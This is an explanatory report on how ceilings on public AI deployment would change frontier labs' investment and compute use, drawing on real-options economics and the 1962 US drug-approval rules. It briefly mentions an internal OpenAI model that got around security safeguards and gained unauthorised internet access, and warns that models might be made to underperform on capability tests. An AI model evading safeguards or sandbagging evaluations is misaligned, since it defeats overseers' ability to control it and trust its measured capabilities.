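# How ceilings on public deployment would change what frontier AI labs build, and for whom

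## What a ceiling on public deployment is and how a lab could respond

A deployment ceiling is a rule or commitment that stops or delays the public release of artificial intelligence (AI) models above a set level of capability or risk but leaves their development legal. It mainly affects frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers the five largest: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. A ceiling is usually meant to keep dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, from becoming widely available. It does not necessarily slow work on stronger models, because a lab that cannot sell a model to the public may still build it and find another use for it.

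Access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable and to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was restricted in spring and summer 2026. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models.

### Kinds of deployment and forms of ceiling

Deploying a model means making it available for use. Public deployment makes it available to anyone who signs up or pays. Limited external deployment gives it to a chosen group of outside organisations, and government-only deployment supplies it only to state bodies. Offshore deployment means developing or offering the model from a country where the ceiling does not apply. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between a lab's best internal model and its best public one.

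The simplest ceiling is a ban on releasing any model above a given capability level. It needs an agreed measure, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for general capability. Suppose a lab's best model is exactly at the threshold when the ban begins, and the lab keeps improving its models by *g* points a month. After *t* months the internal-public gap is *g* × *t*, and it keeps growing while both the ban and the research continue. Under a waiting period, the lab must hold every model for *d* months before release, so the public is always *d* months behind and the gap settles at *g* × *d* unless progress speeds up. After a year, the public would be twelve months behind under a fixed ban, compared with three months behind under a three-month waiting period.

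Under a licence, a lab has to convince an authority that each model is safe enough before releasing it. The lab cannot know how long the decision will take or how it will turn out, so a licence is harder to plan around than a published threshold or a fixed wait. If the lab may deploy a model only to a list of approved customers, it still earns something, and a few outsiders learn what the model can do. In a voluntary hold, the lab withholds a model and can release it at any time, but its competitors are free to release theirs in the meantime.

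Thresholds also give labs a reason to game the tests. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project in August 2026, warned that companies might deliberately make their models underperform on tests. It suggested that auditors could probably detect this, for example by training the model further on the tested tasks and seeing what it can then do. This warning concerned limits on development, but a lab facing a release threshold would have the same incentive.

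### Limits on training and on internal use

A deployment ceiling restricts who may use a finished model. A limit on training restricts whether the lab may make a stronger one, and a limit on internal use restricts what the lab's own staff may do with the finished model. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports two decisions from November 2026 that are examples of these other limits. Anthropic postponed pre-training, the first large stage of building its next model, until at least January. It also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between finishing a frontier model and using it for research on more capable successors. Neither measure directly restricts customers' access.

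Some limits on development work in the opposite direction to a deployment ceiling. The AI Futures Project suggested that frontier labs should have to spend at least 70% of their computing power on external inference, which means answering customers' requests. A further 25% would go to safety research with published results, leaving 5% for research and training to make models more capable. This rule would slow research by shifting computing power to customers, whereas a ceiling keeps the newest model from customers without limiting the research budget. The same proposals include a rule that labs may use only models at least nine months old to automate their own research. The public would then probably have a model before the lab could use it to develop its successor, which the forecasters call a "negative internal-public gap". A deployment ceiling on its own has the opposite effect, because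 the lab can use models internally that it can't release to the public.

### How a frontier lab earns and spends

A lab pays for a model long before it earns anything from it. R&D World quoted Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, calling the upfront cost of training "really big". The final training run is only part of that cost. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Once the model is on sale, each request takes some compute to answer, and customers pay well above what that compute costs. R&D World cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's gross margin on inference had risen from 38% to more than 70% by May 2026.

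Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for a planned stock market listing, and an amendment filed a week later give figures for this pattern. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0bn, up from $11.6bn in the second quarter and $1.4bn a year earlier, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) attributes most of this revenue to customers' use of tokens, the units of data that a model processes, and a smaller part to subscriptions. Operating expenses were $17.5bn, leaving an operating loss of $567m. Without $2bn of non-cash charges for an employee donation programme, the quarter would have ended in profit. Anthropic is therefore close to paying for its research out of sales, and a fall in sales would matter to it.

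Compute is the labs' largest and fastest-growing cost. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10bn in the third quarter, against $433m in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year from a higher base. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to about $50bn of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

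The split of that compute between research and customers matters most for a ceiling. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3bn in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9bn on compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that most of the compute went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. At that share, serving customers cost under $3bn, less than a fifth of revenue. For 2025, Epoch AI estimated from press reports that research compute was $4.1bn and inference compute was $2.7bn, so serving customers took about 40% of the total. Research's share seems to have grown even as sales multiplied, although the two estimates use different sources and may not count the same things.

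Research and external inference draw largely on the same stock of chips, and labs buy much of that stock years in advance. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4bn of future spending, most of it on compute and infrastructure, according to Nolan. But its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Suppose a lab uses 65 units of compute for research and 35 to serve customers. If a ceiling drives away customers who used 10 units, the lab still has to pay for those units, and its researchers would want to use them. A ceiling could therefore increase capability work in the short run. Over a longer period, the lab has less revenue to buy new chips, and the effect reverses.

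The short-run effect is softer because some compute is not under long contracts and labs can rent out what they don't use. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, traced the third-quarter loss to capacity that Anthropic rented at short notice and at a high price. A lab short of revenue could let such contracts lapse first. It could also rent out its spare chips, as SpaceX already does with some of its data centre capacity, whose renters include Anthropic and Google. Moving spare compute into research therefore means giving up rental income, even when the lab cannot cancel that compute.

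How long the reversal would take depends partly on savings. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6bn in cash, short-term investments and available credit. With no revenue and no other costs, this would pay for about three and a half years of compute at the third quarter's rate. If compute spending kept growing fourfold a year, the money would last about sixteen months.

### Why older models go on selling, and for how long

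Assuming no revenue is far too severe for most ceilings. A ceiling on the newest model leaves existing models on the market, and customers who have built products on them do not immediately stop paying. At first, the lab loses only the additional revenue that the new model would have brought.

The older revenue then erodes as competitors catch up, because some customers leave and those who stay can bargain for lower prices. Anthropic's third quarter gives some idea of both effects. Its quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slowdown mainly to models that compared less well with those of rivals, particularly OpenAI's Astra, and mentioned claims that seasonal demand played a part. Price cuts and contractual discounts took about $600m off revenue between the second and third quarters, or about 3.5% of the third-quarter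 total. Competition does not explain that whole sum, since some of the price cuts came with Anthropic's own new model versions. But Anthropic was free to release new versions, and a lab that was not would probably lose ground faster.

The effects of a ceiling depend largely on whom it binds. If one lab holds back voluntarily, rivals overtake it and take its customers. If a ceiling binds every lab in a country, domestic rivals can match the leader but not surpass it. As the leader loses its advantage in quality, competition shifts to price, and foreign developers outside the rule become the main threat.

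Followers may also spend less to catch up than the leaders spent to get there. Epoch AI tested one version of this idea using the share filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If followers can learn from the frontier, they should need fewer experiments and put a larger share of their research compute into final training runs. MiniMax's filing matched this prediction but Z.ai's did not, so the question remains open. A ceiling would remove one shortcut, because competitors cannot train on the outputs of a model they can't access.

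### The four responses and the evidence for each

A lab that cannot release its best model to the public can slow down, use the model internally, sell it to governments or go abroad. It can do several of these at once, so evidence that it is doing one is not evidence against the others.

**Slowing down** means spending less on capability work than the lab would have spent without the ceiling. Compute budgets are growing three- or fourfold a year, so a lab that only doubled its research compute over a year would already have slowed relative to that trend. A postponed training run is weaker evidence, because something other than the ceiling may have caused it. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, an episode that Lotz also describes.

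The best evidence of how a lab responded to a ceiling would be an audited record of what its chips were doing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every workload in hours of chip time and label it as research, internal inference, external inference or monitoring. In their hypothetical example of a deliberate slowdown, capability work falls from 66% of compute to 20%, and serving customers rises to 51%. A ceiling might well reduce the customers' share, which could raise research's percentage even if the lab did no more research, so the absolute amount of research compute would be better evidence. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful activities as capability work, arguing that a company under pressure could otherwise relabel its research.

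**Internal use** is commercially valuable in its own right. Stix and colleagues argue that a lab's most valuable use for an advanced model may be automating AI research, with the model doing the research and engineering that produces its successor. The leading lab would then pull further ahead, and labs might choose to reduce external deployment even if no rule required it. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the core of the company's business plan is likewise AI that improves AI. If that is right, a ceiling on public deployment removes only part of the reason to build the next model.

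A widening gap between a lab's internal and public models shows that development has continued, but some gap is normal because labs have models before they release them. The evidence for a shift to internal use would be stronger if internal inference also rose after the ceiling took effect and models did a larger share of the lab's research. Both are measurable in principle. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the share of AI research that AI performs and the allocation of compute, with a first snapshot from the company itself. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants outside auditors to check such reports, because a lab could use unmonitored chips to do work it has promised not to do.

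**Selling to governments** would show up in contracts for models, or versions of models, that the public cannot buy. A ministry's subscription to an ordinary public model would not count. A rising share of revenue from state customers would be suggestive if it followed the ceiling and did not merely reflect a fall in other sales. Stix and colleagues also mention that labs might merge with government projects or come under partial state control, in which case there might be no sale to observe.

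**Going abroad** can mean that the lab offers a model in one country while withholding it in another, or that it moves its training clusters, its research staff or the legal entity that owns the model. Foreign data centres alone are poor evidence that a ceiling drove a lab abroad, since labs also go there for electricity and land. Even if the lab stays, its customers may buy from a foreign developer whose model is above the domestic ceiling. The domestic lab would then lose sales without adding any foreign activity, and an observer who looked only at that lab could mistake a shift abroad for a slowdown.

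## What the economics of investment under uncertainty predicts

A lab that cannot release its next model to the public will still build it if the model's other uses cover the cost. Economists have studied the similar decision of when a firm should spend money it cannot get back on a project with uncertain income, mostly since the 1980s. Some also worked out what happens when a regulator limits that income. They had factories, power stations and telephone lines in mind, and their results apply only partly to AI.

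### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

An investment is irreversible if the firm cannot recover its money when the project disappoints. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a steel plant. If demand for steel falls, the owner can sell the plant only to another steel company, which faces the same weak demand and will pay little. A training run is even harder to reverse, because the electricity and the researchers' time are gone whether or not the model is any good.

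Pindyck argues that when an irreversible project can wait, a firm should count the option value of waiting as part of the cost of investing now. This is the gain from being able to decide later, when the firm will know more and can drop the project if the news is bad. The firm gives up that option when it invests. Business schools teach that a firm should invest whenever a project's net present value is positive, that is, when its future income, discounted to today, exceeds its cost. Pindyck argues that this rule is wrong for such projects because it compares investing now only with never investing.

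The standard model, which McDonald and Siegel published in 1986 and Pindyck explains, turns this into a rule. The firm should invest only when the project's value reaches a multiple of its cost:

trigger value = β/(β − 1) × cost

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}

Here r is the interest rate. The payout rate, δ, is what the firm forgoes each year by not having the project running, as a share of the project's value. Volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in that value. β is the percentage by which the value of the option to invest rises when the project's value rises by 1%. At the trigger, the option is worth the project's value divided by β. Under the rule, the project must be worth enough to cover its direct cost plus the value of the option the firm gives up by investing.

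When the interest rate and the payout rate are both 4%, the terms in r − δ disappear and β = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²). At 20% volatility, 2r/σ² is 0.08/0.04 = 2, so β and the multiple are both 2. At 40% volatility, 2r/σ² is 0.5, β falls to about 1.37 and the multiple rises to about 3.7. A firm in a business that volatile should wait rather than invest in a project worth three times its cost. Pindyck considered volatility of 20% or 30% a conservative assumption for many projects.

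A deployment ceiling lowers the project's value because the lab loses public sales. It may also raise volatility if nobody knows how long the ceiling will last. But the formula assumes that the project's value can rise without limit, which a ceiling on income prevents. A smaller example shows the effect more clearly.

### A factory with a ceiling on its income

Pindyck illustrated the value of waiting with the example of a factory. *Financial Engineering in Energy Markets* (Siddiqui, 2011), a set of lecture slides, doubles the amounts in his example. In the slides, the factory costs $1,600, takes no time to build and has no running costs. It earns $200 this year. From next year it earns either $300 or $100 a year forever, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10%.

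At 10% interest, an income that starts next year and never ends is worth, today, ten times its yearly amount. If the firm invests now, it pays $1,600, receives $200 at once and expects an average of $200 a year afterwards, which is worth $2,000. The total is −1,600 + 200 + 2,000 = $600. If it waits, it will invest only if income rises to $300. Paying $1,600 next year costs $1,455 in today's money, and the income is worth $3,000. The chance of this is one-half, so waiting is worth ½ × (3,000 − 1,455) = $773. The firm should wait, even though investing now would be profitable.

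Now suppose that a regulator limits the factory's yearly income. The table repeats the calculation for three ceilings, then adds $50 a year that the firm earns by using the factory's output itself. The ceiling does not apply to this $50.

| Case | Income this year | Later income (good / bad) | Value of investing now | Value of waiting a year | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 200 | 300 / 100 | −1,600 + 200 + 2,000 = 600 | ½ × (3,000 − 1,455) = 773 | Wait |
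| Ceiling of 200 | 200 | 200 / 100 | −1,600 + 200 + 1,500 = 100 | ½ × (2,000 − 1,455) = 273 | Wait |
| Ceiling of 160 | 160 | 160 / 100 | −1,600 + 160 + 1,300 = −140 | ½ × (1,600 − 1,455) = 73 | Wait |
| Ceiling of 140 | 140 | 140 / 100 | −1,600 + 140 + 1,200 = −260 | ½ × (1,400 − 1,455) = −27 | Never invest |
| Ceiling of 140, internal use worth 50 | 190 | 190 / 150 | −1,600 + 190 + 1,700 = 290 | ½ × (1,900 − 1,455) + ½ × (1,500 − 1,455) = 245 | Invest now |

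The ceiling of $200 lowers the value of both investing now and waiting by $500, so waiting remains $173 better. Both fall by the same amount because a firm that waited would still have invested in the good outcome. Siddiqui calls the general result the "bad news principle": waiting is worthwhile because it gives the firm a chance to avoid the bad outcome, and the size of the good outcome does not affect the price at which the firm invests. The lower ceilings also cut this year's income, which makes investing now even less attractive. With a ceiling below about $145 a year, the factory cannot cover its cost even in the good outcome, so the firm does not invest.

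Internal use reverses the decision because it makes the factory worth building whatever happens to the price. With an extra $50 a year, the factory earns $150 in the worst case, which is just enough to pay for itself. Since the firm would build next year in any case, waiting would save it only $145, by delaying the $1,600 payment a year, and would lose it this year's $190. Under a ceiling of $140, the firm doesn't build if internal use is worth less than about $5 a year, waits if it is worth between that and about $39, and builds at once if it is worth more.

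With the same internal use and no ceiling, the firm would also build at once, since investing now would be worth $1,150 and waiting $1,045. The ceiling therefore does not make the firm invest sooner. It does remove three-quarters of the project's value, which leaves less room for higher costs. If the factory cost $2,000, the firm under the ceiling would lose $110 by building now, so it would wait, an option worth only $41. A ceiling that does not stop one generation of models could therefore stop a later, more expensive one, unless the value of internal use grows as fast as training costs.

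The example assumes that all uncertainty ends after a year, that the ceiling is permanent and known, and that no rival can take the market. It also assumes that income from internal use is certain and independent of the ceiling, which is questionable for AI. If a lab uses its best model mainly to develop a better one, the gain depends on someone eventually paying for a later model, so a permanent ceiling on every later model would also reduce the value of internal use. The lab would still save money on its own software work and keep any sales to governments.

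### What price ceilings do to a whole industry

In an industry with many firms, new capacity lowers the price. *Irreversible Investment with Price Ceilings* (Dixit, 1991) models a competitive industry in which future demand is uncertain. Without regulation, firms add capacity whenever the price rises far enough above long-run average cost, which keeps it from rising further. When a regulator imposes a lower ceiling, the market price can no longer show how strong demand is. Firms then wait for an even higher "shadow" price, roughly what customers would have paid without the ceiling. As the ceiling falls towards long-run average cost, the shadow price that firms require rises to infinity and investment stops. The factory's limit of about $145 corresponds to this point, because at that yearly income the factory only just covers its cost.

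Dixit also found that a tighter ceiling generally raises the long-run average price, because the industry builds less. This result holds even when the ceiling is above average cost. A ceiling only slightly above average cost stops most investment, because firms still bear all the losses in bad years but earn hardly any extra profit in good ones.

A ceiling can also reduce investment before the price reaches it. Smith (1994), in *Investment, uncertainty, and price stabilization schemes*, showed that as the price approaches a ceiling, a firm slows its investment because it expects that the price will probably fall. Research spending might likewise drop while a lab's public models are still below a capability threshold, since the spending is for models that will be above it. The mechanism is different, though, because AI capability does not tend to fall back the way prices near a ceiling do.

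A price ceiling can increase investment. Roques and Savva (2006), in *Price Cap Regulation and Investment Incentives Under Demand Uncertainty*, studied an industry with a few large firms, which is closer to frontier AI than Dixit's competitive market. Such firms hold back capacity to keep prices high. A ceiling removes that motive, because once the price cannot rise, a firm can earn more only by producing more. Roques and Savva found that this effect dominates when the ceiling is close to the price at which unregulated firms would invest, and that the option value of waiting dominates when the ceiling is low. Investment is highest when the ceiling equals the price at which firms in a competitive market would enter, but the industry still invests less than a competitive one would. Dobbs, in *Intertemporal Price Cap Regulation Under Uncertainty*, similarly found that a monopoly under the best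 possible price cap still builds too little, and that it rations its customers.

These results come from models, and there was little empirical evidence when the theory was being developed. Pindyck wrote in 1990 that the gap between theory and empirical work was "disturbing".

### How a capability ceiling differs from a price ceiling

A price ceiling lets a firm sell everything it makes at a limited price, whereas a capability ceiling lets a lab charge what it likes for permitted models but bars it from selling stronger ones to the public. This is harsher than any ceiling in the factory example for models above the threshold, because they earn nothing from public sales. It is milder for models below the threshold, because the lab can still profit from making them cheaper, faster or more reliable. Some research money would therefore probably move to those models rather than disappear.

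Roques and Savva found that a price ceiling can encourage investment because it stops firms from holding back supply to raise prices. This effect is unlikely to carry over to a capability ceiling, which leaves prices free. A lab with market power can still gain from serving fewer customers at a higher price.

A lab can also use a model it cannot sell to improve its commercial products. In an interview reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one researcher expected labs to train a large model, keep it internal, and distil it into the cheaper models they sell. Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The lab then earns money from the large model indirectly, until the distilled models reach the threshold themselves. Of 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research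 internal, and only a fifth expected public release. They were not assuming a ceiling, which suggests that many thought internal use was valuable enough to compete with sales.

A price ceiling matters only while demand is strong, whereas a fixed capability threshold matters more each year. The theory of permanent ceilings applies poorly to waiting periods, because they only delay sales.

### Temporary and uncertain ceilings

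A waiting period of known length costs a lab little if it applies to every lab. At 10% interest, receiving the same income three months later reduces its present value by about 2.4%. The loss is much larger if only one lab has to wait. If a model would sell well for a year before rivals overtake it, a lab that must hold it back for three of those months loses a quarter of the model's selling time.

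Uncertainty about the rule discourages investment separately from the rule itself. Pindyck points out that unpredictable government policy gives firms the same reason to wait as unpredictable demand, and concludes that stability and credibility may do more to encourage investment than tax incentives or interest rates. In the factory example, suppose demand is steady at $200 a year and the ceiling holds income at $140. Next year the regulator will either abolish the ceiling or make it permanent, with equal probability. Investing now is worth −1,600 + 140 + 1,700 = $240. Waiting is worth ½ × (2,000 − 1,455) = $273, because the firm can stay out if the ceiling becomes permanent. The firm therefore postpones a profitable project only because the regulator's decision is pending.

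In this case, though, internal use worth only $6 a year would make the firm build at once, because the factory would then break even under a permanent ceiling and waiting would no longer help the firm avoid a loss. Uncertainty about a ceiling should therefore slow labs with little use for their own models far more than it slows labs that can use them well.

Pindyck describes investments made in stages, such as developing a new aircraft or drug, where completing each stage gives the firm an option to start the next. Early stages can be worth paying for even when the whole project looks unprofitable, if they reveal whether it will succeed. In a variant of his factory example, building would lose money on average, but a cheap market study is well worth its cost because it lets the firm build only when prices are about to rise. A lab facing an uncertain ceiling similarly has good reason to continue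 small experiments, which are cheap and informative, and to postpone the large training run. If the ceiling might be lifted suddenly, the lab may even want to have a finished model ready, since a competitor that stopped work would need months to catch up.

### Rivals and the rush to release

Waiting is only valuable if the opportunity is still there afterwards. In the factory example without a ceiling, suppose that a rival might take the entire market during the year of waiting. Once the chance of this exceeds about 22%, waiting is worth less than the $600 from investing now, and the firm builds at once. Under a ceiling of $200, the chance would have to exceed 63%. Under a ceiling of $160, building now loses money, so the firm would not hurry however likely a rival was to take the market. A ceiling on every lab therefore weakens each lab's incentive to build early by reducing what it can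 earn, while a ceiling on one lab leaves the others' incentives in place.

The investment rule leads to a similar conclusion. Pindyck notes that the payout rate δ can represent the entry of competitors, since their progress adds to the cost of delay. At 40% volatility and a 4% interest rate, raising δ from 4% to 50% a year reduces the required multiple from 3.7 to about 1.2. The option to wait is therefore worth very little to a lab that would lose half a project's value by delaying it for a year. This conclusion is weaker for long projects, because competitors also erode a project's value while it is being built. Pindyck reports that when construction takes time, a high enough δ raises the investment trigger again.

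Frontier labs appear to lose a lot by waiting. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that the leading developer's median frontier release comes one week after a rival's. In the paper's model, developers choose each month whether to pay for a new frontier version or let the current one age. A cartel that maximised their joint profit would release less often than they do when competing. If that is right, an industry-wide limit on releases could spare labs some spending that each makes only because the others do. The model also implies that more frequent releases would be better for society, but that result accounts for customers' benefits and developers' costs, not the dangers that a ceiling is meant to reduce.

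*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) does include those dangers. Each lab in the model gains from being early but bears only part of the risk of catastrophe that its speed creates. Gan compares the risk when labs race with the risk when they follow a common rule. If development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, removing the commercial contest first closes more than 90% of the gap between the two. If the chance is 25%, it closes 69%. These percentages depend on the assumed risks and on the order in which Gan removes the causes of the gap, and averaging over both orders lowers them to 65% and 44%. Even so, the prize for leading seems to matter a great deal to how fast labs go.

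A ceiling on public release might not stop labs from racing internally, because the first lab to automate research could be the one that leads when public sales resume. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying the company will lose to its rivals if it does not manage this.

Announcing a ceiling in advance can bring investment forward if existing products are exempt. Suppose that the ceiling of $140 begins next year but exempts any factory that already exists. A firm that builds now gets the full $600, and one that waits will never build, so the firm builds now instead of postponing as it otherwise would have. Without the exemption, building now would be worth −1,600 + 200 + 1,200 = −$200, and the firm would have no reason to rush.

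A lab cannot train a frontier model quickly, but it can hurry the release of one that is nearly ready. If a rule exempts models already on the market, labs would probably release models early with less testing, then invest less in models that the rule would cover. *Real Option AI* (2025), a theory of when labs release models, predicts that a developer will publish less just before a major release. If a lab publishes little in the weeks before the rule takes effect, observers could easily misjudge whether it has slowed down or is about to launch.

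### Economic models of AI release rules

Recent models of AI release mostly cover who should get a finished system and when, not whether a restriction changes what labs build next. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) compares public release with early access for defenders, who use the time to repair weaknesses before attackers get the same model. It considers five AI models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview. The benefit of early access depends on the gap between the defenders' model and the attackers', not on the absolute level of capability. This is an argument for setting a ceiling relative to what attackers already have, but it leaves open how the delay affects the developer's next investment.

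*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) deals more directly with developers' incentives. One company creates a general-purpose model and decides how openly to release it, and another adapts it to a specialised task. The regulator sets a threshold for what counts as open source and a penalty for falling short. The general model's performance before adaptation determines whether the penalty or the threshold has more influence on its creator's release decision. The same rule could therefore change one lab's behaviour but not another's.

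Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines a different kind of ceiling, a limit on the monthly risk of catastrophe. This limit caps the risk but not the delay, so a regulator can also promise a latest date for development only if safety research is productive enough. A ceiling on public release has a comparable link to safety research only if the authority lifts it in return for evidence that the model is safe. Developers could then use safety research to reach the market, and could spend on it some of the money that the ceiling discourages them from spending on capability work.

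### Computing power already bought

A lab buys computing power and later decides what to run on it. The theory so far treats these as a single investment decision, but a ceiling affects them at different times.

Compute already under contract is a sunk cost, so a lab should ignore what it paid and put the chips to their best remaining use. Suppose again that the lab loses customers who used 10 of its 100 units of compute. If researchers get all 10, research compute rises from 65 units to 75, or by about 15%.

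Progress rises by less than compute does, because extra chips have diminishing returns. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes in its baseline case that the pace of research grows with the square root of the compute used, which would make the lab about 7% faster. The gain is modest, but a supporter of the ceiling might hope for research to slow down.

The lab may not give researchers all 10 units, however. Anthropic says in its filing that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, so other customers may be waiting to use the permitted models. If not, the lab would have to cut prices to fill the capacity. Gan cites an estimate that the short-run price elasticity of demand for AI tokens is just above one, so a 10% price cut increases use by slightly more than 10%. Revenue would barely rise, and research would be the more attractive use. But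 a ceiling can also lower the value of research if that research was mainly meant to produce the next public model. The lab's use of the spare chips therefore depends on whether serving customers or research has lost more value.

Some of the capacity will suit research less well than the rest. Gan notes that Anthropic warns investors it may be left with poorly suited leased or dedicated infrastructure if its needs change. Selling or renting out the surplus is easiest when only one lab has too much. *Mandatory Unbundling and Irreversible Investment in Telecom Networks* (Pindyck 2004), a Verizon-commissioned paper on shared telephone networks, explains that resale often fails to make equipment investments reversible because when the whole industry is weak, every firm wants to sell and few want to buy. A ceiling on all frontier labs could similarly leave many labs with spare chips and few buyers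 or renters. If rental prices were low, the labs would give up little income by using those chips for research.

The ordinary theory applies to the decision to buy more compute, because that decision depends on expected income. Lower expected sales make new chips less worth buying, and uncertainty about the ceiling adds a reason to wait. In the example, research now has 75 of 100 units. If the lab's total stock ends up 13% smaller than it would have been without the ceiling, research falls back to 65 units and has gained nothing. For a lab whose compute doubles every six months, a pace that Anthropic's spending recently matched, delaying growth by little more than five weeks would be enough to erase the gain. A longer delay would make research slower than it would have been without the ceiling.

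Long contracts delay that turning point, because deliveries continue for some time after the lab stops ordering. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company also plans to set up its own data centres, which are harder to give up than rented capacity. Gan's model cannot be used to date the turning point, because it assumes that the total stock of compute grows at the same rate whatever the rule. A ceiling announced well before a lab signs its next contracts would reduce capability work sooner than one announced just after.

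## Drug approval in the United States after 1962

Since 1962, a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has had to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works. Economists have studied the rule's effects for half a century. Their findings give some idea of how an industry responds when it may develop a product but not yet sell it.

### What the amendments changed

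A 1938 law required companies to show only that a new drug was safe. If the FDA did not reject the drug within a set period, the company could sell it. In 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver's subcommittee began hearings on companies that charged high prices for drugs of doubtful value. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that the hearings alone would have produced a new law. Thalidomide, a drug that caused birth deformities in Europe, changed the prospects for one. The FDA had kept it off the American market under the 1938 law, but some American doctors had received it for experimental use.

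Congress then passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Companies had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they could advertise only the effects they had proved. The amendments also removed the deadline for the FDA's decision. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) gives rough average approval times of seven months before 1962 and 27 months from 1967.

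Of the forms a deployment ceiling can take, drug approval is closest to a licence. A company could look for new compounds and test them on animals without permission, but it could not sell them to American patients until the FDA agreed. The resemblance is imperfect because the 1962 amendments also gave the FDA control over trials in people, which restricted the later stages of research. The rule also covered every new drug, whereas a capability ceiling exempts weaker models. Drugs already on sale stayed on the market unless a later review found them ineffective, much as a ceiling on the newest AI model leaves older ones available.

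### The fall in new drugs

Peltzman counted new chemical entities, drugs based on a single compound that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced 41.5 a year on average from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Other new products, mostly combinations of existing drugs, fell from about 298 a year to 94.

To find out how much of this the law caused, Peltzman estimated how many new drugs would have appeared without it. In his model, the number of drugs that companies want on the market depends on how many prescriptions patients fill and how much they spend on doctors. Each year, companies close part of the gap between that number and the number already available. Peltzman fitted the model to the years 1948 to 1962, where it explained 80% of the variation, and projected it forward. It predicted 41 new drugs a year after 1962, about 25 more than companies introduced, and he attributed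 the whole difference to the amendments.

One objection is that introductions were already falling, from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman's model explains nearly all of that fall without any change in the law, and then predicts a recovery. His estimate depends on that recovery, which never happened and was projected from only 15 years of data. If introductions had stayed at 27 a year without the amendments, the law would account for a loss of about 11 drugs a year rather than 25.

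The FDA at first replied to its critics that only unimportant drugs had disappeared. Peltzman tested this against expert judgments. Using the American Medical Association's evaluations, he classed 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as unproven, ineffective or worse value than an alternative, compared with 9 of 94 drugs from 1964–70. This suggests some improvement. But at the earlier rate of one in five, about eight of the 41 drugs predicted each year would have been questionable, so removing all of them would explain only a third of the shortfall. In California and Illinois, expert committees chose which drugs public assistance programmes would pay for, and were no more likely to list a drug from after 1962 than an earlier one. Peltzman concluded that his results would have been much the same if Congress had simply imposed "an arbitrary marketing quota".

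If Peltzman was right, a licence meant to keep out bad products worked largely as a limit on all new ones. He estimated that the net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. However, that estimate leaves out drug safety, and preventing harm is the main purpose of a ceiling on AI. Testing may also be worth more to buyers than Peltzman thought. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared American and European rules for medical devices and found signs that the stricter American tests produced valuable information.

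### The comparison with Britain

Peltzman's model includes only the demand for drugs, so it counts anything else that changed after 1962 as an effect of the law. Grabowski and colleagues list several possibilities. Researchers might have exhausted the easier discoveries during the 1950s. Thalidomide might have made doctors and companies more cautious whatever the law required. Better methods of detecting side effects had made safety testing more expensive, and companies might have adopted them even without the law.

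All of these should have affected Britain too. In 1963 Britain began to review the safety of drugs before sale, but it did not require formal proof that they worked until 1971. Grabowski and colleagues therefore used it as a control. For each country, they counted the new drugs that its laboratories discovered and brought to the home market, then divided that number by the industry's research spending about five years earlier. The table gives the results as new drugs per $100 million of research, in 1963 dollars.

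| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 23.2 | 40.8 |
| 1962–66 | 5.4 | 23.2 |
| 1966–70 | 3.9 | 14.4 |
| 1970–74 | 2.9 | 6.1 |

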